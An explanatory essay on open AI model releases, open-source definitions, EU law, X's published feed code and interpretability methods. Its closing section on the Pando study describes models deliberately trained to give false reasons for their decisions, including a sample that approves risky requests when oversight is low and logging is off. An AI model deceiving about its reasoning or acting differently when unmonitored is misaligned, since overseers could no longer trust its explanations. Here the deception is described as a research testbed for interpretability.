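# Open AI releases: whether publishing a model makes it understandable, and when to withhold it

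## The parts of an AI model and what "open" can mean

An AI model is software that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its developer, usually a company but sometimes a university or a public research group, decides how much of it to publish. The developer can keep the model on its own machines and sell access, or put it on a public website for anyone to download. Developers have called many of the options in between "open".

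The choice raises two questions. The first is whether outsiders who study the published parts can explain why the model behaves as it does, or check what its developer claims about it. The second is what people can do with the model, for good or ill, that they could not do before. These questions can have different answers, though people tend to conflate the two in public debate, as if a release that helps users must also inform them. Anyone can run a downloaded model without knowing how it works. An investigator can learn a great deal from a full inventory of the training data, even though the inventory doesn't let anyone run the model.

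### How training produces a model

Programmers specify line by line what most software does, but most of a language model's behaviour is determined by its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers produced by a learning process. Programmers write the code that sets up this process. The code lays out an arrangement of arithmetic, called the architecture, and fills it with arbitrary starting numbers. It then gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), compares the prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) explains that people fix in advance the rules by which information passes through the model, while training produces the weights.

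*K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives unusually full figures on training. The largest model has about 379 billion weights, all set by training rather than by hand. In the first stage, pre-training, its developers trained it on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. They then trained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. In the last stage, post-training, they trained a separate copy of the model in each of five areas, including search and scientific reasoning. They used a program to check and score each copy's results, and adjusted the weights to favour whatever had succeeded. They then merged the five copies into one model and finished training it on worked demonstrations.

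The code for training a model can be short. *Lessons From Microgpt* (mukhal, 2026) describes how the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy fitted the complete procedure for training a very small language model into about 200 lines of Python, with a note at the top that everything else "is just efficiency". A fuller program of Karpathy's, which trains a small chatbot and gives it a web page, has around 8,000 lines, and *nanochat* (Willison, 2025) puts the cost of a training run at about $100. The weights can take up far more space than the code. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. They make up nearly all of the model's 1.56 terabytes on Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, while several of the Python files beside them are between 7 and 23 kilobytes each. Reading one weight a second would take about 89,000 years. Large projects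 do need more code than Karpathy's (the K2-Horizon team published 17 repositories), but people wrote that code, and other people can read it.

### What a developer can publish

A developer can publish or withhold each of the following parts separately.

| Part | What it is | What a stranger could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model code | The instructions that define the architecture and run the model | They could study the design, and run the model if they also had the weights. |
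| Training code | The instructions and settings that carry out the learning process | They could repeat the procedure on data of their own, given enough computing power. |
| Weights | The numbers that training produces | They could run the model privately, train it further for purposes of their own and pass it on. |
| Training data | The text, images and other material that the model learned from | They could search it for errors, private information or the answers to test questions, or train another model on it. |
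| Test results | Scores and reports on what the model can do and what risks it poses | They could compare the model with others and, where the tests are public, run them again. |
| Documentation | The developer's description of the model, its uses and its limits | They could learn what the developer believes it built, but would need other parts to confirm it. |
| Surrounding system | The standing instructions, filters, monitoring and tools around a model in a finished product | They could see which rules the product adds to the model, and look for ways around them. |

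The surrounding system is easy to forget because chatbot users never use the model without it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that developers who publish weights often keep private the tool connections and prompts that make a model useful in practice. A person who downloads the weights therefore does not get the product, and test results from the downloaded model may not apply to the product.

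### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

Most releases are described as closed, open-weight or open-source. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through the developer's service, which may be a chat page or an API (an interface that lets other programs send it requests). Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, even if the developer keeps everything else private. An open-source model comes with its weights, its code and enough information about its training data for others to study, use, modify and share it. These terms apply to individual models, since one company can release more than one kind. In the survey of model families by Stoltz and colleagues, OpenAI and Google sell access through a service and also offer weights for download, while Anthropic offers its Claude models only through a service.

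Open-weight and open-source differ more than their similar names suggest. Tan and colleagues write that "source" used to mean the complete blueprint of a program, and that open weights supply only the finished artifact. Open weights are still useful. After Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, seven companies were soon selling access to it through the marketplace OpenRouter, most of them at Moonshot's own price (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Few people own machines that can hold a model of that size, but they no longer depend on Moonshot to run it for them.

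Earlier writers often treated release as a choice between open and closed. In 2023 Irene Solaiman, then at Hugging Face, proposed a gradient of six levels instead, which became a common reference. From most closed to most open, the levels are a fully closed model, which nobody outside the developer can use; gradual or staged release, in which the developer publishes a model in steps; hosted access through the developer's own website; access through an API; downloadable weights; and a fully open model, with all its parts available. The gradient is still useful, though it combines several different choices in one scale. Staged release concerns timing, an API concerns the means of access, and a download concerns which parts the developer releases. A developer can also offer the same weights to everyone or to a few approved laboratories, with or without licence conditions. *Reimagining Open Source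 and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the debate as having moved towards which parts a developer discloses, to whom and under what conditions. It cites DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model of January 2025 whose developers released its weights and described its training methods but did not release the training data. The model was placed in Class III, "Open Model", the lowest of three classes in a grading scheme called the Model Openness Framework.

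### The dispute over what open source requires

The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works and inspect its components, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. The organisation adapted these four freedoms from the free-software movement.

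People need access to a system's components to exercise these freedoms, so the definition requires the developer to supply what it calls the preferred form for making modifications. This consists of the parameters, the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the system, and "sufficiently detailed information" about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". That information must include a complete description of all the data, including where it came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it. It must also list the data that is publicly available or on sale and say where to get it.

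Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* notes broad agreement that training data, code and parameters are the key elements of an AI system. The disagreement is over whether developers can publish a description of the data instead of the data itself. The wording of the Open Source AI Definition does not require developers to make the training data available, as BigDATAwire (2024) reported at the time. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* is somewhat stricter and sorts data into four classes. The developer must share data that it may legally redistribute. It must say where to find data that is public, or that others can obtain or buy. Only data that it cannot share, such as medical records, may stay private, and the description should then be good enough for others to assemble a dataset of the same structure, as a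 hospital might do from its own patients.

The Open Source Initiative gives two reasons for not requiring developers to release all their training data. First, privacy and copyright law often let a developer train on data that it may not share, so requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude it from medicine. Second, training data is not equivalent to source code, because programmers edit source code to change a program, but people who want to change a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. The volunteers who helped draft the definition judged the code for training and data processing more important for modifying a system than the data itself.

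Critics in the free-software movement do not accept this. The OSPO Alliance (2025), a network that promotes open source inside organisations, summarised their positions in a set of slides. The Free Software Foundation would call an application that depends on undisclosed personal medical data nonfree as a whole, but grants that using it might be ethically excusable. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy did not yet know whether publicly available training sets are the only way to respect users' rights, and expected a reasonable answer to take at least a decade. Smith and colleagues summarise another argument, that training data works like source code because the weights encode its statistical properties.

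The Open Source Initiative has the better case on the freedom to modify a model, since anyone with the weights and the training code can retrain it on new material without seeing the original data. Its critics have the better case on the freedom to study a model, because even a careful description of a dataset does not let an outsider check whether it contained a particular person's letters or a particular exam. The Initiative itself concedes that training data is important for study. It is also hard to prove that the published information would let a skilled person build an equivalent system. The only sure test is to build one, and few could afford to do that for a large model.

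Other critics say the definition requires too much. The same OSPO Alliance slides include the objections that people have made thousands of variants of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, without its training code or data-processing code, and that none of the leading commercial releases met the definition. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, five passed: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. Most of these came from non-profit or research groups. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed under different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing parts, unsuitable terms or both. The Open Source Initiative presents these results as a trial run and does not certify models.

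The Open Source Initiative's definition is deliberately neutral on harm. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose, which rules out a licence that forbids, for example, weapons work. The Initiative regards safety as a separate issue, so a model could meet every requirement and still be one that its developer should have withheld.

### "Open" as a selling point

Many companies call their models open without meeting this definition, because the label is attractive and the definition is demanding. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, observes that many AI firms claim only some of the four freedoms, and only under specific conditions. Critics use the term "open-washing" for marketing a system as open while withholding what others would need to examine or rebuild it. Llama is the usual example. Tan and colleagues recount that open-source developers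 have objected to the restrictions in its licence and to Meta's right to revoke permission.

A model's developer is not always the one who mislabels it as open source. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently describing Kimi K3 as "open weight" in its own materials, but Yicai Global ran the headline *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The difference matters because the Moonshot AI licence does not give everyone the freedom to use the model without permission. A business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million over any twelve months, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it may use K3 commercially.

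### What the label changes in European law

A developer whose model counts as open source has fewer legal duties in the European Union. The EU's AI Act regulates providers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, every such provider must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers must also keep technical documentation for the authorities, supply documentation to companies that build on the model and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there, but providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these three duties.

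To qualify, the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on usage, under a licence that allows access, use, modification and distribution without monetisation. A licence that lacks any one of these rights does not count, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you*. On that reading, Kimi K3's licence would probably fail. The provider does not have to publish the training data or the code that produced the weights, so a model can be open source under the Act but fall well short of the Open Source Initiative's definition. *Open Source and AI*, an analysis by the French consultancy inno3, calls the Act's definition minimalist and warns that it invites open-washing.

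Under the exemption, a company that publishes its weights and little else may owe the authorities less information about how it built its model than a company that publishes nothing. The Commission justifies the exemption on the ground that open models already provide transparency, but the waived technical documentation covers the training process, testing, computing resources and energy consumption, which nobody can read from the weights.

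The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can request documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), though models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A package of amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the main changes as later deadlines for high-risk systems, new prohibitions and simplifications. The package left the rules for general-purpose models in place, according to DLA Piper, another law firm.

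The exemption does not cover the most powerful models. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", meaning possible large-scale harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers of such models must test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. A fully open model can fall below the threshold. The largest *K2-Horizon* model uses about 23.6 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 17 trillion tokens before post-training. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per token for each weight in use, that training took roughly 2.4 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the threshold.

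## What published code tells you about a model's behaviour

The European Commission exempts open-source models from some duties because it considers them transparent already. There is an older argument of the same kind about source code. It has three steps:

1. A program's code specifies its behaviour.
2. So anyone who can read the code can find out how the program behaves.
3. So a developer who publishes the code makes the program understandable.

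Step 1 is roughly true of a payroll program or a pocket calculator, but false of programs that learn. Step 2 is weaker than it looks for programs of any kind. The social network X, formerly Twitter, is a good test of both steps. It published code for its main feed in 2023 and for a redesigned version in January 2026, and added to the newer code in May and August. The feed now runs on a model of the same general design as a chatbot's, and researchers have run experiments on the live feed whose results anyone can compare with the code.

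### Ordinary software

*Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Kroll, Huey and other computer scientists and lawyers, argues that publishing source code is neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an automated decision to account. Experts miss faults in long programs, and computer scientists proved decades ago that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will ever do a given thing. A program's behaviour also depends on its environment. In the article's example of the lottery for certain United States visas, a losing applicant could read flawless code for the draw and still not know whether officials ran it once or repeated it until they liked the winners. Outsiders also have no easy way to confirm that an organisation runs the code it published. Publication is unnecessary, the article argues, because an organisation can use cryptography to commit itself to a secret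 rule in advance and later prove that it applied the same rule to everyone.

Faults can go unnoticed for years in code that anyone can read. Researchers found the Heartbleed bug in 2014, about two years after it entered OpenSSL, a widely used open-source encryption library. The bug let attackers read private data from the memory of web servers.

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) gives three reasons why people can't see how an algorithm reaches its results: companies keep it secret, most people can't read code, and a machine-learning system combines so many learned numbers that even its engineers can't follow the calculation in human terms. Publishing code removes the secrecy for the parts the company publishes. Being unable to read code matters less than it did in 2016, since people can now have an AI model read it for them. But neither helps people follow such a large calculation,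 which isn't written in the code anyway.

### One scoring rule, two rankings

Suppose a program ranks posts by the rule

score = w1·x1 + w2·x2

where x1 measures how recent a post is and x2 how often the reader has replied to its author, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Training sets the two weights. Post A is new and comes from a near-stranger (x1 = 0.9, x2 = 0.2). Post B is older and comes from a friend (x1 = 0.3, x2 = 0.8). One company trains the program on people who mostly respond to news, and another trains it on people who mostly respond to their friends.

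| Training data | Learned weights | Score of post A | Score of post B | First in the feed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who respond to news | w1 = 2, w2 = 1 | 2.0 | 1.4 | A |
| People who respond to friends | w1 = 1, w2 = 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | B |

The two companies run identical code but rank the posts in opposite orders. Anyone reading the code can work out that A comes first whenever w1 is larger than w2, because A leads by 0.6 on recency and B leads by 0.6 on familiarity. Which weight is larger depends on the people in the training data, and the code contains nothing about them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, made the general point in a 2023 analysis for the Knight First Amendment Institute that two recommendation models with different algorithms and the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same algorithm and different data.

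A defender of the argument could count the weights as part of the code. Step 1 then holds, but the developer has to publish much more than what programmers wrote, and step 2 becomes harder to defend. Anyone can interpret two weights, but large models have hundreds of billions. What researchers can learn from that many is a separate question.

### Twitter's release of 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts that a user follows with posts from strangers. The system first gathers candidate posts. A neural network then estimates how likely the user is to like each one, reply to it, report it and so on. A formula turns these estimates into a score:

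score = sum, over all actions, of (action weight × predicted probability of the action)

Twitter's staff chose the action weights, which are separate from the learned weights inside the neural network. After further adjustments and filters, posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed.

Narayanan thought the formula was the most important thing Twitter disclosed, and pointed out that it wasn't in the code. Twitter stores the action weights elsewhere because it changes them often, so it had to publish them separately. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, by the developer ernests, shows that the code contained placeholders instead. The weight for a reply that the post's author answers, for example, was set to 0.0, and staff could change it to anything between −10,000 and 10,000 without new code. Nobody could tell from the code alone whether Twitter promoted or demoted posts that started such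 conversations.

Twitter's separate file settled that question, though press accounts of it differ. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (Messing, 2023) gives the file's weights as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 27 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author answers. Twitter soon replaced these numbers, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new weight for a reply as 13.5. In 2026, journalists were still repeating the old figure of 27.

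Twitter didn't publish the trained models or the data behind them, which would have exposed users' private behaviour. It also withheld most of the code for detecting posts that break its rules, so that spammers couldn't study it. Narayanan concluded that outsiders therefore couldn't use the release to explain why Twitter had recommended a post to a particular person, or why it amplified some kinds of content. Even the plainest rule in the code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, didn't show how many more readers those posts gained, and only Twitter could measure that. A post that ranks higher gets more responses, which change its later scores, so the gain in readers could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold.

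Many readers also misunderstood the parts that Twitter did publish. Some said Twitter was suppressing posts about Ukraine, but Messing traced the code to Spaces, the company's live audio product. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* (mjtsai) reproduced another widely shared claim, that a like multiplied a post's reach by 30, a retweet by 20 and a reply by only 1. According to Messing, those numbers belonged to a search tool that helps gather candidate posts. In the actual ranking formula, a reply counted for many times more than a like. Fortune (2023) found that even technically skilled readers could understand little of the code without knowing how the company used it.

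### The releases of 2026

In January 2026 X published the code of a redesigned feed. X (2026) explains that the new ranker, Phoenix, is a transformer, the design behind most language models, and that its code comes from Grok-1, an early language model from Elon Musk's company xAI. That code produces a model that writes when it is trained on text, but an adapted version trained on records of who liked and replied to what produces a model that ranks posts.

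X's 2023 ranking formula already used predicted probabilities, so a researcher quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) is mistaken in describing it as a fixed calculation from the number of likes and shares. The change was in how the system made those predictions. The old network used many signals that engineers had designed, while Phoenix learns mostly from a user's recent history of likes, replies and other responses. Engineers therefore specified less of how the system ranks posts and left more of it to training.

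X also published less about its priorities than it had in 2023. The January code named 15 actions that the model predicts, but PPC Land (2026) found no action weights, training data or trained model. PPC Land also found nothing about ad ranking, although Musk had promised the code for advertising posts ten days earlier. X told users that it withheld the action weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that the release gave a false impression that outsiders could use it for an audit.

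Musk had promised a new version every four weeks, but the next large one came in May, after almost four months. It included a small, two-layer trained version of Phoenix that anyone could download and run. People can use it to see how the parts fit together, but its learned weights differ from the live model's, so its rankings are weak evidence about anyone's actual feed. X's documentation still gave the scoring formula without the numbers.

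The release of 13 August went much further. The published code grew by a factor of 10 to 15, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. It included the action weights and the visibility filters, which Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026) describes as production code with the real coefficients. X still withheld the systems in which Grok predicts whether a post breaks the rules. According to an anonymous guide to the release, *What's missing* (2026), it also withheld the live ranker's learned weights, the advertising auction and several cut-offs for filtering posts, which the code set to a dummy value of 9.99.

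JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August code, counts about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. The formula multiplies the report weight by the chance that this viewer will report the post, and doesn't count reports that other people have made. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. Readers soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly announced that one report cancels 468 likes, and X had to add a long comment to the code to explain the mistake.

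Even a reader who understands this can't predict a ranking without the trained model. Suppose Phoenix gives a post a 10% chance of a like, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report. These contribute 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.117, or 0.033, to the post's score. If Phoenix put the chance of a report at 0.1% instead, the sum would be 0.05 + 0.10 − 0.234, or −0.084. On those three terms alone, the post would drop below every post with a positive score. The drop comes from a difference of one report in 2,000 viewings, and Phoenix estimates the chance of a report using learned weights that X hasn't published.

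It has also long been unclear whether X runs the code it publishes. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to check this. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported that X gave some outside researchers early access before the August release, and that they trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system themselves. This is good evidence that the code works, but it doesn't establish that X's servers use the same code with the same settings. An investigator could confirm that only with access to the running system.

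### What experiments on the feed found

Even people with all of Twitter's code needed experiments to learn what its feed did. Before Musk bought the company, Twitter had kept a random group of users on a chronological feed for years. Huszár, Ktena and colleagues (2022), most of them at Twitter, compared these users with others on the algorithmic feed. Their study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, covered nearly two million accounts. In six of the seven countries they examined, the algorithm boosted politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left, and Twitter said it didn't know why.

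For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected posts from the algorithmic and chronological Twitter feeds of about 800 users and asked the users about them. They did this in February 2023, a few weeks before Twitter published its code. Of the political posts that the algorithm chose, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them.

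In a 2023 field experiment on how X's feed algorithm affects people's opinions, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 active American users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2026), those who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed used X more, took on more conservative policy priorities and were more likely to follow conservative activists. The algorithm showed them more conservative and activist posts and fewer from traditional news outlets. Users who moved in the other direction hardly changed, probably because their chronological feed was still full of accounts they had found through the algorithm and kept following. A reader could not have predicted this result from the code, even with the trained model, because it depends on what people do after they see the posts.

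Researchers can also create test accounts, which don't reflect any real person's habits. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara ran 120 of these before the 2024 American presidential election, for *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*. Accounts they had set up to lean left or right were shown more from their own side. New accounts, which followed nobody, were shown a feed that leaned right.

None of this shows that anyone at X wrote a rule to favour the right. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research suggests the model learned that angry posts get responses, and that populist and right-wing accounts post more of them. On his account, Musk does not need programmers to write in a preference. This fits what Milli and colleagues found about anger, but it remains a hypothesis. A deliberate rule in an unpublished part of the system could produce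 the same slant, and so could a user base that had moved to the right. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to change one part of the system at a time and see how the feed changes, which only X can do at present.

### What readers did learn from the code

The strongest counterargument is that the published code did answer many questions about X, some of them awkward for the company. Most of those answers concern the parts that people wrote by hand. JOPR found a rule in the August code that stops one author from filling a feed. The author's first post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%, and the share never falls below 25%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^k, where k is the number of posts by that author already ranked. Another rule takes a quarter off the score of any post from a stranger, and of replies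 and reposts from accounts the user follows. If two users follow each other, the weight on a predicted reply to an original post rises from 5 to 20. The code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections, with the relevant law quoted beside it.

Code also shows a system's inputs and objectives. X's notes on the May release list a user's IP address, followed topics and mutual followers among the inputs. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased to find no sign that Twitter predicted how long a user would pause on a post, because a feed that rewards pausing promotes things people can't help staring at. The 2026 code includes this prediction. Its weight in August was small, at 0.004 per second, so two minutes of expected viewing counted for about as much as a like predicted with certainty. Without the two releases, outsiders would have struggled to notice that X had changed its objective.

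Readers have used the code to check public claims, including X's own. ETV Bharat notes that X has always denied "shadow-banning", or reducing the audience for someone's posts without telling them. The August code has two sets of visibility rules, and 26 of the checks apply only when the viewer doesn't follow the author, so X can drop a post from strangers' feeds while followers still see it. Whether this counts as shadow-banning is debatable, but X can no longer plausibly deny that it limits some posts' reach in this way. The code also casts doubt on the claim in X's documentation that the company had removed every hand-engineered feature and "most heuristics". That may be true of the inputs to Phoenix, but many hand-written rules still act on its output.

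The code Twitter published in 2023 contained labels for posts by Musk, by prominent Democrats and by prominent Republicans, and many people took them as proof that Twitter boosted or buried these accounts. Wiedemann still described them in January 2026 as revealing a preference for Musk's posts. Messing had read the surrounding code and found that the labels fed statistics to Twitter's system for testing new features. When Twitter deleted the labels, it also described them as code for collecting statistics. Messing's reading is better supported. It means that Twitter was tracking how changes affected its owner's posts, but it doesn't settle whether Twitter boosted them by some other means.

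Later evidence on that question came from outside the code. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% and retweets by 238% from about 13 July 2024, larger increases than for comparable accounts. But Musk endorsed Donald Trump that day, so public interest could explain much of the rise.

A rule in the published code is fairly good evidence that X has such a rule. The absence of a rule is much weaker evidence that X has none, because X may have withheld the part that contains it, or the model may have learned something equivalent. Readers can find even less in a language model's code. A feed surrounds its model with dozens of hand-written rules, while Karpathy's 200-line program, for instance, has no rule on any subject the model might discuss. The closest equivalents in a chatbot are the instructions and filters around the model, which developers often keep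 private.

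## What published weights let researchers understand

A language model's weights determine most of what its code does not specify. But the weights are only a starting point for explaining a large model, and researchers disagree about how much progress they have made.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can explain a model's outputs by what happens inside it. The word also refers to the research that tries to explain them this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys one branch of that research, mechanistic interpretability, and gives two criteria for it. Researchers must examine the model's internal parts as well as its inputs and outputs, and they must test causal claims by changing those parts and observing the effect. For example, a researcher might find a correlation in which some internal number is high whenever a model refuses a request.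 If forcing the number down stops the refusals, the researcher has evidence that it helps cause them.

Having a model's weights is different from being able to predict its outputs. Someone who has the weights can run the model to see what it does with any one input. But an auditor usually cares about inputs that nobody has tried, and there are far too many to run, so the auditor needs a shorter description of the model's behaviour that also holds for those inputs. Such a description can predict behaviour without explaining it, just as sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. To count as an explanation here, the description must also identify the internal steps that produce the behaviour.

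### Complete access and its limits

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) starts with a network that recognises objects in photographs. Its code, like Karpathy's, is short enough for students to understand. After training, researchers can read every weight and inspect every step, but they can't explain how the network tells a cat from a dog except by giving the whole calculation.

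Lillicrap and Kording's reason is that some skills can't be compressed into a few rules. Applying three rules in order is enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, but nobody has found a short set of rules for playing Go well, even though people have long written instruction books on it. Recognising objects is probably more like Go, because it depends on many separate facts about the world. For instance, balloons are made of rubber or foil, and children and clowns often hold them, which nobody could derive from a general principle. At the time, researchers could not readily shrink networks trained on a standard set of photographs below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions.

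This is a good argument against expecting a short description of everything a model does. It is a weaker argument against explaining a particular answer, since what a model has learned about balloons is mostly irrelevant to its answer to a tax question. Lillicrap and Kording also set a very high standard by suggesting that a useful description would let programmers write a capable network without training it. An auditor doesn't need to understand nearly that much, just as a mechanic can find out why a car won't start without being able to design one.

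Philosophers of science distinguish two kinds of opacity in neural networks. A model is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. It is training-opaque if they can't say how its weights came from its training data. One way to find the source of each kind is to start with a model anybody can follow, such as a decision tree (a flowchart of simple questions), and add one property at a time that might cause opacity. A small tree is still easy to follow when its questions concern continuous quantities such as height. But a tree with a million branches is hard to follow even if each branch is as simple as before, so size alone is enough to cause inference-opacity.

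Training-opacity has a different cause. Networks usually learn from small batches of examples in random order, and the final weights depend on that order. Even a network with two weights can be training-opaque, because the weights don't record which examples changed them. Better tools for summarising a large calculation could therefore reduce the first kind of opacity, but researchers would also need the training data and a history of the training run to reduce the second.

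### How researchers work from weights to an explanation

Researchers usually begin by running the model and recording its activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, has 26 layers and passes 2,304 numbers between them for every token. A recording of a single token therefore contains about 60,000 numbers, not counting those computed within the layers.

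A researcher can then measure which parts of the input affected the output. Suppose the model must answer yes or no. Before it produces a word, it computes a score for each candidate, called a logit. The researcher takes the difference between the two scores and calculates how sensitive it is to each input token:

Δ(x) = logit_yes(x) − logit_no(x)

s_t = ‖∂Δ(x) / ∂e_t‖

Here x is the input, e_t is the list of numbers that represents token t when it enters the model, and s_t is the size of the gradient, which measures how fast Δ changes as those numbers change. A large s_t means that a slight change to the token's representation would change the answer a lot. The calculation runs backwards through every layer, so it requires the weights. The gradient is only a local measure, so it may not predict the effect of replacing one word with another.

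Gradients show which words matter but not what the model computes from them. To learn that, researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something a person can name. Early studies found that many individual neurons, each of which contributes one number to a layer's activity, responded to apparently unrelated things, which made them poor candidates for features. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores concepts as overlapping combinations of neurons.

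A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate the overlapping combinations. It converts an activation into a longer list of features, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list. In a common form, its equations are:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|f_i|

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x | The activation to explain, a list of numbers recorded from the model (no longer the model's input, as above) |
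| f | The list of feature strengths, usually many times longer than x; f_i is the strength of feature i |
| W_e, b_e | The encoder's learned weights and offsets, which turn an activation into features |
| ReLU | A function that replaces every negative number with zero |
| W_d, b_d | The decoder's learned weights and offsets; each column of W_d is one feature's direction, with its length fixed at 1 |
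| x̂ | The rebuilt activation |
| L | The loss, which training makes as small as possible |
| λ | A number chosen by the researcher that sets how heavily to penalise active features |

The first term of the loss penalises errors in rebuilding the activation, and the second penalises the use of many or strong features. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x = (1.2, 1.6), and there are three feature directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If we ignore the offsets, the autoencoder could rebuild x exactly from the first two directions, with strengths 1.2 and 1.6, at a penalty of 2.8λ. It could also use the third direction alone, with strength 2, at a penalty of 2λ. Training favours the second description because its penalty is smaller. That doesn't prove the original model uses the third direction in its calculation, and much of the dispute about these tools is over whether the features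 they find are ones the model actually uses.

Researchers usually name a feature by having another AI model read the passages that activate it most strongly and write a description. They can extract millions of features this way. Barez and colleagues list several known faults of the method, including features that never activate, duplicates, and features that change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

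Once researchers have identified features, they look for a circuit, the chain of features through which an input leads to an output. Anthropic (2025) described a method for finding circuits in language models, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's closed models. They gave the model an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which it completed with "Austin". Their diagram showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the answer became "Sacramento".

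The substitution makes this convincing because the diagram correctly predicted the effect of a change that its makers had not used to draw it. Without that test, the diagram could be just a plausible story about the model. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledged that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Pando, a test with known answers

It's hard to check explanations of ordinary models because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University avoided this problem in *Pando* by training 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to follow rules that the researchers had chosen. Each model made yes-or-no decisions about buying a car, watching a film or violating a safety policy. Each input had ten fields, such as a car's price and colour, and the hidden rule was a randomly generated decision tree that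 used one to four of them. The researchers kept only models that followed their rule more than 95% of the time.

They also controlled what the models wrote about their own decisions. A third of the models learned to give an honest reason after each answer, a third to give no reason, and a third to give a false reason based on entirely different fields. In the paper's illustration, a policy model answers yes if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. It falsely attributes its answer to an unauthorised user, a complex request and a low trust score. The sample input meets all six conditions, so a reader who saw only that case would have no reason to doubt the false explanation.

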